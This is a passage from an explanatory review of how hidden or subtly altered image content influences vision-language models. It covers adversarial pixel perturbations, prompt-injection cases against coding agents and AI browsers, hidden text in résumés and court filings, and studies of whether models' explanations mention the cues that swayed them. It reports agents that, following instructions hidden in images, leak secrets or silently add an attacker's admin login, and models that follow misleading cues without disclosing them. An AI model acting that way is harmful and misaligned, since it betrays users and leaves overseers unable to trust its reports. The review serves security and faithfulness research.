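No model can tell such a pair apart. A model that gives the same answer to both images is right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy on the pair is exactly one half. The researchers confirmed this on 18 pairs, where the scores behind the model's answers were identical for both images, while the scores differed in all 18 control pairs. If a share $\kappa$ of the pairs in a test match exactly, accuracy can't exceed $1-\kappa/2$, so if 20% of pairs match, the maximum is 90%.

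A close-up taken from the original file can raise that ceiling, but longer reasoning or a second look at the same input can't. The researchers designed the pairs to check whether systems waste effort on reasoning when the evidence is missing, not as an attack. But the missing evidence could also mislead a person supervising a model, who sees a decisive detail in the original file and reasonably assumes that the model received it.

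An exact match hides a difference from the model but can't insert a message. A researcher also has to construct the match, and the study doesn't show that ordinary photographs often match by accident.

### Small changes calculated against a model

The other way to hide content is to slightly shift the colour values of an ordinary image. An attacker chooses the shifts so that their effects add up inside the model. This method doesn't depend on resizing.

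Researchers limit these shifts with a perturbation bound. The most common one is the limit $\epsilon$ from the tests of blended text, which is the most that any single colour value may change. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, no value moves by more than about 6% of the full range. An alternative limits the combined size of all the changes,

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. This allows larger changes in some places in exchange for smaller ones elsewhere. As with blended text, neither bound guarantees that a person won't notice.

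In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal weights and can calculate how each colour value in the image affects the output. Changing one value slightly has almost no effect, but even a 224×224 image has 150,528 values, and small changes to many of them can add up. The companies behind commercial models keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to prepare the image on other models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

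In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used white-box access to change how models talk about a picture. They wanted answers that still addressed the user's question but had a slant, such as an optimistic reading of a falling share price. They tested three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with $\epsilon = 32/255$, or about 12.5% of the range. The table gives some of their results as the percentage of answers that met the attacker's aim.

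| Aim | Model | Clean image | Clean image with typed instruction | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | MiniGPT-4 | 18 | 61 | 44 |
| Negative tone | InstructBLIP | 26 | 2 | 18 |
| Answer in Spanish | MiniGPT-4 | 0 | 79 | 80 |
| Answer in Spanish | LLaVA | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Promote an investment scheme | MiniGPT-4 | 0 | 36 | 51 |
| Include the attacker's link | InstructBLIP | 0 | 1 | 31 |

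The altered images sometimes worked better than a typed instruction, which suggests that they can bring out behaviour that training had suppressed. But they didn't always work. InstructBLIP gave fewer negative answers with the altered image than with the clean one. Halving the bound to 16/255, which makes the changes harder to see, cut MiniGPT-4's positive answers from 44% to 26%.

A separate model rated about 96% of the answers as still relevant to the question and the picture, so a user might not suspect anything. This attack also doesn't need a model that can read, since all three models failed to recognise even black text on a white background. A filter that searches images for words would therefore find nothing.

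JPEG compression removed most of the effect. MiniGPT-4 then gave positive answers to 23% of questions and negative answers to 10%, close to or below the rates for clean images. The paper describes random noise as similarly effective at removing the effect, but it reports 66% positive and 32% negative answers with noise, which contradicts that claim. When the researchers adapted the attack by adding a patch that a person could see, it produced positive answers 52% of the time despite compression.

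### Disrupting an answer or choosing it

An altered image may change a model's answer without producing the answer the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two outcomes separately in *VisInject*. They chose seven target phrases, such as a web link or a request for the user's card number, and altered seven ordinary photos and screenshots by at most 16/255. Four open models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters then answered 15 harmless questions about the clean and altered versions of each image, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

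| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A model judge considered the change substantial | 46.6% |
| Answer contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Answer contained the phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The success rate would be 66% if an evaluation counted any changed answer, but almost zero if it required the exact phrase. In one of the two exact cases, a model described a screenshot of computer code as a web browser and included the attacker's link. Partial cases were vaguer; in one, a model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number, although the target phrase asked for a card number.

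The 66.4% is also an average across four models. Three changed nearly every answer, and the fourth, BLIP-2, changed none of its 2,205. BLIP-2 shrinks the image further and compresses it into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, which may remove the attack's changes to the image. The attack may also have been badly suited to BLIP-2's design, and the researchers didn't run the experiment that would distinguish these explanations.

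The near-zero rate for exact phrases applies to this attack, not to altered images in general, because attackers who have a model's weights can make it output exact phrases. Liu and Lao first created a strange-looking image that encoded the phrase, then used a general-purpose program to convert it into faint noise they could add to any photo. They believe this conversion lost the exact wording. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each image directly against the model, with twice the bound, and got the attacker's link into 22% to 31% of answers. Earlier white-box attacks that Liu and Lao cite controlled LLaVA's output at least 80% of the time.

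### Transfer to commercial models

An image that succeeds in influencing one model may not influence another, even among open models. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) reports average white-box success rates above 92% on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. But when the researchers prepared images on BLIP-2 and tried them on InstructBLIP, several standard techniques for improving transfer made little difference.

A slant transferred between open models but not clearly to a commercial one. Images that Zhang and colleagues had prepared on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's positive answers from 13% to 47%. On GPT-4o, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, so the changes to the images may have had some effect. These figures overstate the attack's effectiveness because the researchers tried ten versions of each altered image and reported the best.

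Attacks that aim to make a model misidentify what a picture shows have transferred much better. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered images so that models would treat them as showing a chosen target picture. On 1,000 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across five commercial models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier method averaged about 45%.

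*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) gives examples of how this could affect content moderation. Commercial models labelled altered violent images as safe and described them as, for instance, people walking near a wall. In another example, an altered image misled GPT-5.5 when the model reasoned at length but not when it answered directly. This is a single case, but it is a reason to test models both with and without reasoning.

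When the researchers amplified the pixel changes, they could make out contours of the target picture. This may help explain why the changes work across models. Different models learn to recognise similar outlines and objects, so a faint trace of a kitchen can lead many of them to recognise a kitchen. Producing an exact sentence probably depends more on the details of a particular language model.

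In 2026, Cisco researchers tested a way to make a message already in an image easier for models to use. They built on a link that Balakrishnan and colleagues had found between attack success and the distance between an image and its text in an embedding model. They took images of harmful requests in tiny, blurred or rotated letters and made changes of up to 12.5% to reduce this distance in four open embedding models. They did not use the target models to prepare the images. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) describes the method.

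The share of requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with rose from 0% to 28% on heavily blurred text and from 0% to 22% on text rotated by 90 degrees. GPT-4o's share rose from 0% to 16% on the rotated text. Much of the increase came from the text becoming easier for the models to read. For blurred text, Claude's empty answers fell from 39 of 50 to 14. For 6-pixel text, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and it complied with only one request. Claude's refusals on rotated text fell from 27 to 19, so the changes may also have made it less inclined to refuse.

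The researchers selected 50 requests that both GPT-4o and Claude had complied with as typed text but not as degraded images, so these percentages don't estimate how often the attack would work on typical requests. The selection set the starting rate at zero, and if answers vary between attempts, some requests would have succeeded on a second try without any changes. This matters most for 8-pixel text, where Claude's rate rose to only 8%, while in the earlier study it had complied with 10.5% of all requests at that size. It matters little for heavy blur, where the earlier rate was 0.7%.

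Cisco also suggests that the altered text could be legible to a model but not to a person or to text-recognition software. Such text would get past filters that extract and check the words in an image. Cisco's post reports no test of this with people or such software.

None of these results shows that a small pixel change can make a leading commercial model output an exact phrase. Liu and Lao tried once, uploading their most successful image to GPT-4o. The model mentioned distortion in the picture, read the code correctly and left out the attacker's link. One attempt on a 2024 model, with no saved transcript, can't establish that transfer is near zero, and Liu and Lao leave a systematic test to future work. For now, ordinary legible text is a better-documented way for an attacker to get an exact result. It triggered precise tool calls in 47% to 85% of Chen and colleagues' attempts.

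## What has hidden image content done in real products and documents?

Researchers have used instructions hidden in images to make commercial coding assistants leak secrets and add a login system nobody had asked for. People have also put hidden text in real preprints, résumés and court filings, but most of it was probably aimed at software that extracts a document's text, not at models that look at the page. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of hidden image content harming anyone outside a test. That conclusion is tentative because incident records are incomplete and a victim might never learn that an image was the cause.

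### Two demonstrations on coding assistants

In July, DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced an attack called InkJect. The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository, and a developer then asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference. In one test, the developer asked for a basic website information page. Without notifying the developer, the model also added a member login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access to the back end.

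DeepKeep says the attack worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that it informed OpenAI and Anthropic. Success rates varied between models, but the announcement gives neither the rates nor the sample sizes. The company also has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, since the same announcement promotes its products. The announcement is evidence that such an attack can work, but not of how often it does.

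Some of the hidden text was white on a white background. The two whites must have differed slightly, because a model can't read letters in an image that exactly match the background. Most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested could transcribe similar near-white text. DeepKeep also reports that distorted text got past text-recognition scanners while remaining legible to the models, but gives no figures.

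All four models now have successors, which may be harder to attack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These tests cover prompt injection in general, so they don't show how well Opus 5 resists instructions hidden in images.

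Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. The attacker proposes a change to a software project that includes a PNG image and a conventions file with an instruction for AI agents to use the image. Later, an agent working on an ordinary task reads the instructions in the image, opens files containing secrets such as passwords, and copies those secrets into the code in disguised form.

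The words in the image didn't need to be faint, because a human reviewer may read the code and never open the image. Putting the words in an image also hid them from automated checks. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged the attack as severe when the proposal contained the instruction in plain text.

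### Same model, different tool

The ASSET team got opposite results from the same model in different coding tools. In Cursor and Antigravity, Claude Sonnet read the image and wrote the secrets into the code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, Sonnet read the same convention but refused to follow it, responding that exposing secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the team tried. Malwarebytes doesn't report how many attempts the team made, so the leak rate for each tool is unknown.

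Each of these tools is a harness, a program built around a model. For the theft to work, the harness has to load the image, and the model has to read the text and accept it as a legitimate convention. The harness then has to let the model open the secrets and change the code. The difference in outcomes probably comes from the instructions and safeguards in each harness, though it isn't clear which mattered most. Legibility doesn't explain it, because Sonnet had read the convention before it refused.

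A model's success rate in one tool may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The theft of calendar data that Trail of Bits demonstrated also depended on the surrounding software. For coding agents, Malwarebytes recommends restricting access to secrets, inspecting attachments that aren't text, and watching for unusual attempts to read credentials. Restricting access would limit the damage even if a model followed instructions hidden in an image.

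### Screenshots and added icons

Many AI browsers and computer-use agents work from screenshots, so faint text on a web page can reach them as pixels. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes how the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this against Perplexity's Comet browser. A screenshot contains only pixels, so the words must have come from the image, whether the model read them directly or received them from text-recognition software.

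Agents can also make mistakes when the added image content contains no instructions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added harmless icons to screenshots and tested whether 19 models still clicked in the right place. They used 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, and two specialised models had handled all of them correctly before the icons were added.

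A vision-language model suggested which icons to add and where, and a program found the closest matches in a large collection of real interface icons. The program rejected icons that covered too much of the correct target or looked too much like it. If the model under test still clicked correctly, the next round built on the most promising attempt, for up to five rounds of three attempts each. As a control, the researchers added random icons in random places.

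The table shows how often some of the models missed the target at least once, as a percentage of the screenshots they had handled correctly without added icons.

| Model | Up to 3 random icons | Up to 15 random icons | Chosen icons, one round | Chosen icons, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 22.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.4 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.3 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
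| GUI-Owl-7B | 8.5 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 51.7 |

These percentages count an attack on a screenshot as successful if any attempt worked, so they overstate the risk from a single altered screen. But the chosen icons caused many of the errors. Claude clicked on one of them in 15.3% of the screenshots. The models almost never clicked on the random icons, so the errors with those icons must have come mostly from other things on the screen or from ordinary variation in the models' answers.

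The researchers optimised the chosen icons in the table against UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Icons optimised against GUI-Owl-7B misled Claude almost as often, in 21.9% of screenshots, so the weakness isn't specific to one model. The choice of icon seems to matter more than its exact position. When the researchers chose icons the same way but placed them at random, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed the target in 27.4% of screenshots, compared with 33.0% when they also chose the positions.

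A person could easily see these icons but might not find them suspicious, because they came from real interfaces. Even the smallest random icons took up 3% of the screen's width and height, so they were larger than the 64-pixel icon in the 4K desktop screenshot. The attacker in this experiment also knew the correct target and could edit the screenshot directly, while a website's owner can normally change only that site's pages. The test ended after one click, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have recovered from the mistake.

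### White text and the text layer

Most of the hidden text found in circulation has been in documents such as PDFs. A PDF can store its words as text, separately from how the page looks. Software that extracts this text layer gets the words whatever their colour or size, while software that turns the page into an image gets only what the page shows.

| How the software reads the page | Text in exactly the page's colour | Text slightly darker than the page |
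|---|---|---|
| Extracts the text layer | All the words | All the words |
| Turns the page into an image | Nothing | Faint letters, if they survive resizing |
| Scans a printed copy | Nothing | Faint letters, if they survive printing and scanning |

Some systems use both a document's text layer and its page image. A wrong answer from such a system doesn't show that the image influenced the model unless the investigator removed the hidden words from the text layer.

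### Preprints and résumés

Walsh (2026) recounts in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. A researcher named Lin identified 18 such manuscripts. These findings show that some authors tried to influence reviews, but not that any review changed.

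The best figures on how common hidden text is come from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of the researchers and uses the team's detectors in its products. About 1% of the résumés contained hidden material. That share spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of résumés with hidden material kept growing because the company received more résumés overall.

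More than 90% of the hidden passages contained lists of skills or invented experience rather than instructions. This text could improve an applicant's score in software that matches keywords.

One of the team's two detectors gives a vision-language model both the page image and the extracted text, then asks which words are missing from the image. The model did not find the flagged passages in the image, so they are good evidence of text hidden from human readers, but not evidence that a model can read such text from pixels. The other detector looks for suspicious formatting, such as letters smaller than 4 points or very close to the background colour. Its colour limit allows grey text about 3% darker than a white page, which some models might be able to read from an image.

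The study counted attempts and did not measure whether they changed hiring decisions. Experiments with synthetic résumés in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that any advantage from injected text shrinks as more competing résumés contain it. When most or all of them did, the text no longer gave a consistent advantage.

A screening system can protect itself from much of this by passing on only the words that a person would see on the page. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines this step with filters for suspicious wording, and places the document's text in a marked block that the model's instructions describe as untrusted data. In tests on 104 synthetic documents, the marked block alone stopped every attack, while 16.7% of attacks still worked against the other steps without it. But the screener was simulated and programmed to follow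 only instructions outside the block, so the block was certain to stop every attack. Real models are less reliable, and a similar defence reduced but didn't stop the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested.

### Court filings

In July 2026, a plaintiff in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with hidden instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI system that read it to agree with the filing. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed the extra white space. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no effect there. After a warning, the plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, according to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (Harris Beach Murtha, 2026). On August 6, the judge withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

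The hidden words were in the document's text layer. Tom's Hardware staff revealed them by copying the heading and first paragraph into a word processor, according to the site's article *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The case is therefore not evidence that a model could have read them from an image of the page.

Two months earlier, lawyers in Brazil had tried something similar on a court that did use AI. They hid an instruction telling the court's AI not to challenge their documents, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. The court's system, Galileu, flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about US$16,000. The article also describes a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers at PromptArmor got hidden text past vLex's legal AI assistant, Vincent. When a user asked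 Vincent for quotations from the document, a fake login screen appeared that would have sent anything typed into it to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Paper filing removes the original text layer, but not every way of hiding text. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, the Connecticut plaintiff pointed out that a paper filing could still contain pale grey text, which the court would then scan. An AI system would have to read the words from the scanned image, either directly or through text-recognition software.

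## Do models mention the image content that influenced them?

Models often don't mention the image content that influenced them. In the main experiment on this question, models named visual cues less often than written ones, and they almost never named the subtlest visual cues, even when those cues had changed their answers. A model that names a cue may still follow it. In a later experiment, a model began mentioning misleading hints much more often but followed them no less. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models and from cues a person could see, so it is weak evidence about truly faint content.

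### Why an explanation can leave out a cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and it can have either property without the other.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a model's written explanation might omit a cause. First, a model computes many things in parallel, while a written explanation presents one step at a time and usually follows a single route to the answer. Second, several routes can lead to the same answer, so the one in the text may not have been necessary. The paper cites research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a stored approximation for adding numbers of about that size, but when asked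 how it got the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column.

Barez and colleagues expect an explanation to include the critical causes of an answer, but not every internal step. By that standard, an explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. In earlier tests with text hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

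Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful, because any short account of a complex computation leaves things out. When they gave models more computation for their answers, the rate at which models mentioned hints rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence an answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. The two sides disagree about whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful, but neither treats an omission as evidence that the hint had no effect.

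Readers may also miss an influence if they see only a model's answer and not its preliminary thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a text-only reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither, so about two thirds of the answers left it out.

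### Thicker boxes and written hints

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended these tests to images. They took 100 questions that asked which of two objects in a photo, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. They then added textual cues unrelated to depth and a rough visual counterpart for each.

| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
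|---|---|
| A hint naming one answer | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Each question had two versions, one in which the cue pointed to the right answer and one in which it pointed to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between them, the accuracy gap, measures the cue's influence. Suppose a model gets 20 of the 100 questions right only when the thicker box is around the correct object, and 6 right only when it is around the wrong one. The gap is 14 points. To check that a gap wasn't due to chance, the researchers calculated

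$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are those two counts. Here the result is about 7.5, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

The researchers examined explanations only for cues with a statistically significant gap, and calculated mention rates from the questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 judged whether each explanation relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out. Even a model that always mentioned the cues that influenced it might not score 100%, because some answers may change for unrelated reasons. In the example above, 6 answers changed in the direction opposite to the cue, so a similar number of the 20 that changed toward it may have done so by chance.

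Four of the 12 models tested (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. These four mentioned cues far more often than the others, whose rates were close to zero however large the gap. Training on examples of written reasoning, without reinforcement learning, made no clear difference.

Even the four models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. They mentioned explicit hints most often, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or which side an object was on. The true rates for o4-mini may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning.

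In some explanations, the model reasoned toward the right answer and then abruptly chose the other one. In one case, the model's explanation described a refrigerator as farther away than a door, but its answer was that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals could alert a reader to a cue that the explanation didn't mention, but they were less common with visual cues, where the explanations were already least informative.

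### Is the image the problem, or the subtlety?

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use, and their results on two existing image collections fit this idea. When telling water birds from land birds, the 12 models mentioned relying on the background in 41% to 94% of the relevant explanations. When judging whether a celebrity's hair was blond, they almost never mentioned relying on the person's gender, although blond hair was more common among the women in the collection.

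Gender influenced most models less than the background did, but that can explain only part of why they mentioned it less. o4-mini's accuracy gap was 11 points on the bird images and 7 on the hair images, yet it cited the background 87% of the time and never cited gender. The bird result also shows that models can mention a visual cue that influenced them when it is large and easy to justify.

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) compared misleading hints typed in the prompt with the same hints written in the image. They gave four Qwen models maths problems contained entirely in the image, then had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the hint had influenced it. Most hints were about equally influential in either place, and their influence was about equally easy to detect.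 This suggests that models don't mention box thickness more because the cue is subtle than because it is visual. But Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models mentioned even written hints less often when the hints were in the image, so the question isn't settled.

One hint, disguised as a line of debugging output, had too little effect to study when given as typed text but a clear effect when written in the image. The researchers think subtle hints may be more influential in images than in text.

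Another judge didn't know about the hints and had to decide only whether the model had relied on text or on the image. With typed hints, this judge did worse on the models trained to reason at length, because their long, fluent explanations seemed to be based on the picture. A person checking an explanation usually doesn't know which cue to look for either.

### Removing an object instead of adding a cue

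All those hints were artificial. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) instead made about 5,300 test cases from about 3,400 photos, using an image editor to remove one small object, such as a backpack, in each case. They measured how much each removal changed the probabilities that eight open models gave each answer, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the object.

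Models' explanations only weakly tracked what influenced them. The correlation between how often they mentioned an object and the effect of removing it averaged 0.20 and 0.13 on the two sets of questions when models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. The correlation was higher with the second method for every model, so reasoning written in advance isn't necessarily a better record of what mattered. The editing itself caused some of the measured effect, but in a check on one model, passing images through the editor without removing anything had a much smaller effect than removing an object.

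A cruder score gave very different results. It counted a failure only when removing an object changed the model's top answer and the explanation didn't mention that object. Every model scored between 86% and 96%, mainly because most removals didn't change the top answer.

### Naming a cue and following it anyway

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested whether models that mention cues are better at resisting them. They added marks to an image, a sentence to the prompt, or both, to suggest one of the answer options. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple when there were no marks, but with misleading marks on the image, it said the polygon was red and didn't mention the marks.

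The researchers recorded whether each response chose the wrong answer that the cue endorsed, which they call a targeted error. They also recorded acknowledgment, meaning any explicit mention of the cue, whether the model accepted or rejected it. The table shows how many of 50 polygon scenes fell into each of the four possible outcomes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had answered all 50 correctly without cues.

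| Outcome | Misleading marks only | Misleading marks and text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed and acknowledged | 4 | 43 |
| Followed silently | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and acknowledged | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted without mention | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text raised targeted errors from 44 to 49 and cut silent errors from 40 to 6. An evaluation that counted only silent errors would have recorded a large improvement. The relationship between the measures is

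$$\text{silent errors} = \text{targeted errors} \times (1 - \text{share acknowledged}),$$

so silent errors can fall because the model follows the cue less often or because it admits to following it more often. Here the whole fall came from the second: the share of errors that the model acknowledged rose from 9% to 88%. The sentence gave the model another reason to choose the wrong answer, and it was also easy to quote.

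The model's explanations mentioned the marks hardly any more often when there was also a text cue. Of the 49 explanations that accompanied errors, 35 mentioned only the text, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. So 41 of the 49 left out the marks, compared with 40 of 44 when the marks were the only cue. A score that accepts a mention of either cue would hide most of these omissions.

The rise from 44 to 49 is small and could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons in the study. The fall in silent errors is far too large to be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the model disclosed the influence much more often but did not resist it more.

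### Differences between models

The next table gives the results for all four open models, on polygons and on photos with a recoloured object. Each cell shows the number of targeted errors, with silent errors in brackets.

| Images | Model | Scenes | Marks only | Marks and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 (40) | 49 (6) |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
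| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |
| Photos | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 (19) | 57 (49 or 50) |
| Photos | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
| Photos | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 (12) | 27 (14) |
| Photos | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 (7) | 24 (23) |

Adding text increased targeted errors in every row. Silent errors fell for three of the four models on polygons but rose for all four on photos. Qwen3.5-9B gives the clearest evidence that a model can mention a cue and still follow it. With both cues present, it acknowledged at least one in all 48 polygon scenes but still followed them in 24.

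Commercial models also varied in how often they followed the cues and mentioned them. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them, while Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 and didn't mention them in 4. On recoloured photos, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 0 of 48 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. The samples are small and the procedures differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

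Asking models to disclose more didn't reliably help. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence and mention any cues, its silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from 6 to 0, but it still made 39 targeted errors. On 65 photos, the same request raised targeted errors from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors rose in seven and fell in three. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly found that higher rates of acknowledgment tended to go with lower accuracy in two older models working with text.

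Another experiment tested whether a good explanation could correct a misled model's answer. On 50 photos with misleading cues, the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B continue from the explanation it had written for the same photo without cues. It got 30 right. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answer, and 1 right when given the explanation with the answer removed. These results show that an explanation can change a model's answer mainly by stating an answer, but they don't show that visual reasoning is useless, because the edited explanations contained mostly general remarks.

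### A star on a chest X-ray

A model may also leave something out because the task didn't call for it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) adapts an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla inserted into a chest scan. Shin added a yellow star or a translucent disc to the left or right side of 12 chest images, making 48 altered images. Each object was 4% of the image's width.

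Shin gave four models each image with two instructions. The first was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the second was to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial. Shin also used the second instruction with unaltered images, to check for false reports. The table shows how often each model reported the star and how often it reported an object that wasn't there.

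| Model | Star, counting ribs | Star, open description | No object, open description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 79% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 18% |

The disc gave similar results. GPT-4o's false reports mean that some of its 96% may have been guesses, but they can't explain a difference this large. After the experiment, Shin found that two of the 12 images were duplicates and two weren't X-rays. Leaving those out didn't change the pattern.

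The open instruction is broader than the other one, but it also specifically asks about artificial objects. A plain request to describe the image might have produced fewer reports. The experiment is evidence about what models leave out, not about hidden influence, because it doesn't show that the star affected the rib count.

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the people in the original experiments were too, and that an omission can be dangerous even when it follows from the instructions. In a related test with written radiology findings, GPT-4o nearly always reported a life-threatening second problem when asked for all significant findings, but did so only 8% of the time when asked for a detailed assessment of a nodule. Claude Opus 4.8 was much less affected, reporting the second problem in at least 83% of cases under the narrower instruction.

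As a second check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed GPT-4o-mini's narrow reports alongside the original findings and caught the omitted problem in all 24 cases. It also raised a false alert in 3 of another 24 cases where there was nothing to find.

### Three readings of an omission

Suppose a model totals column C in the desktop screenshot and its explanation doesn't mention the pale line in the corner. There are at least three possible reasons:

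- **It didn't perceive the line.** Resizing may have erased the words, or the model may have failed to read them.
- **It perceived the line but didn't report it.** The words may have changed the total without appearing in the explanation.
- **It judged the line irrelevant.** It may have read the words and set them aside, as a person would with a clock in the corner of the screen.

Only the second is a failure of the explanation. The third is correct if the line is incidental, but a mistake if it says that column C excludes March.

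Asking the model directly what the line says can help rule out a failure to perceive it. Shin's open instruction did this for the star, at least for the images on which a model reported it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't ask their models to identify the marks, so they can't tell whether the models behind the 41 explanations that omitted the marks failed to perceive them or failed to report them. Some of those explanations may even be accurate, if the model followed only the text.

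Direct questions can suggest the answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text-only models that were asked about a hint afterwards confirmed 99.4% of the time that they had seen it. According to the study, they may have said so only because of the question. A model could also notice the pale line only when asked about it.

Telling the second reading from the third requires evidence independent of the explanation, such as a comparison of the totals with and without the line. That comparison can also reveal a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, where the content changes the answer but the model can't identify it, so even an honest explanation would leave it out. The thicker boxes may have worked this way, and so may the tiny pixel changes that attackers calculate.

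## How can an investigator show that one part of an image changed the output?

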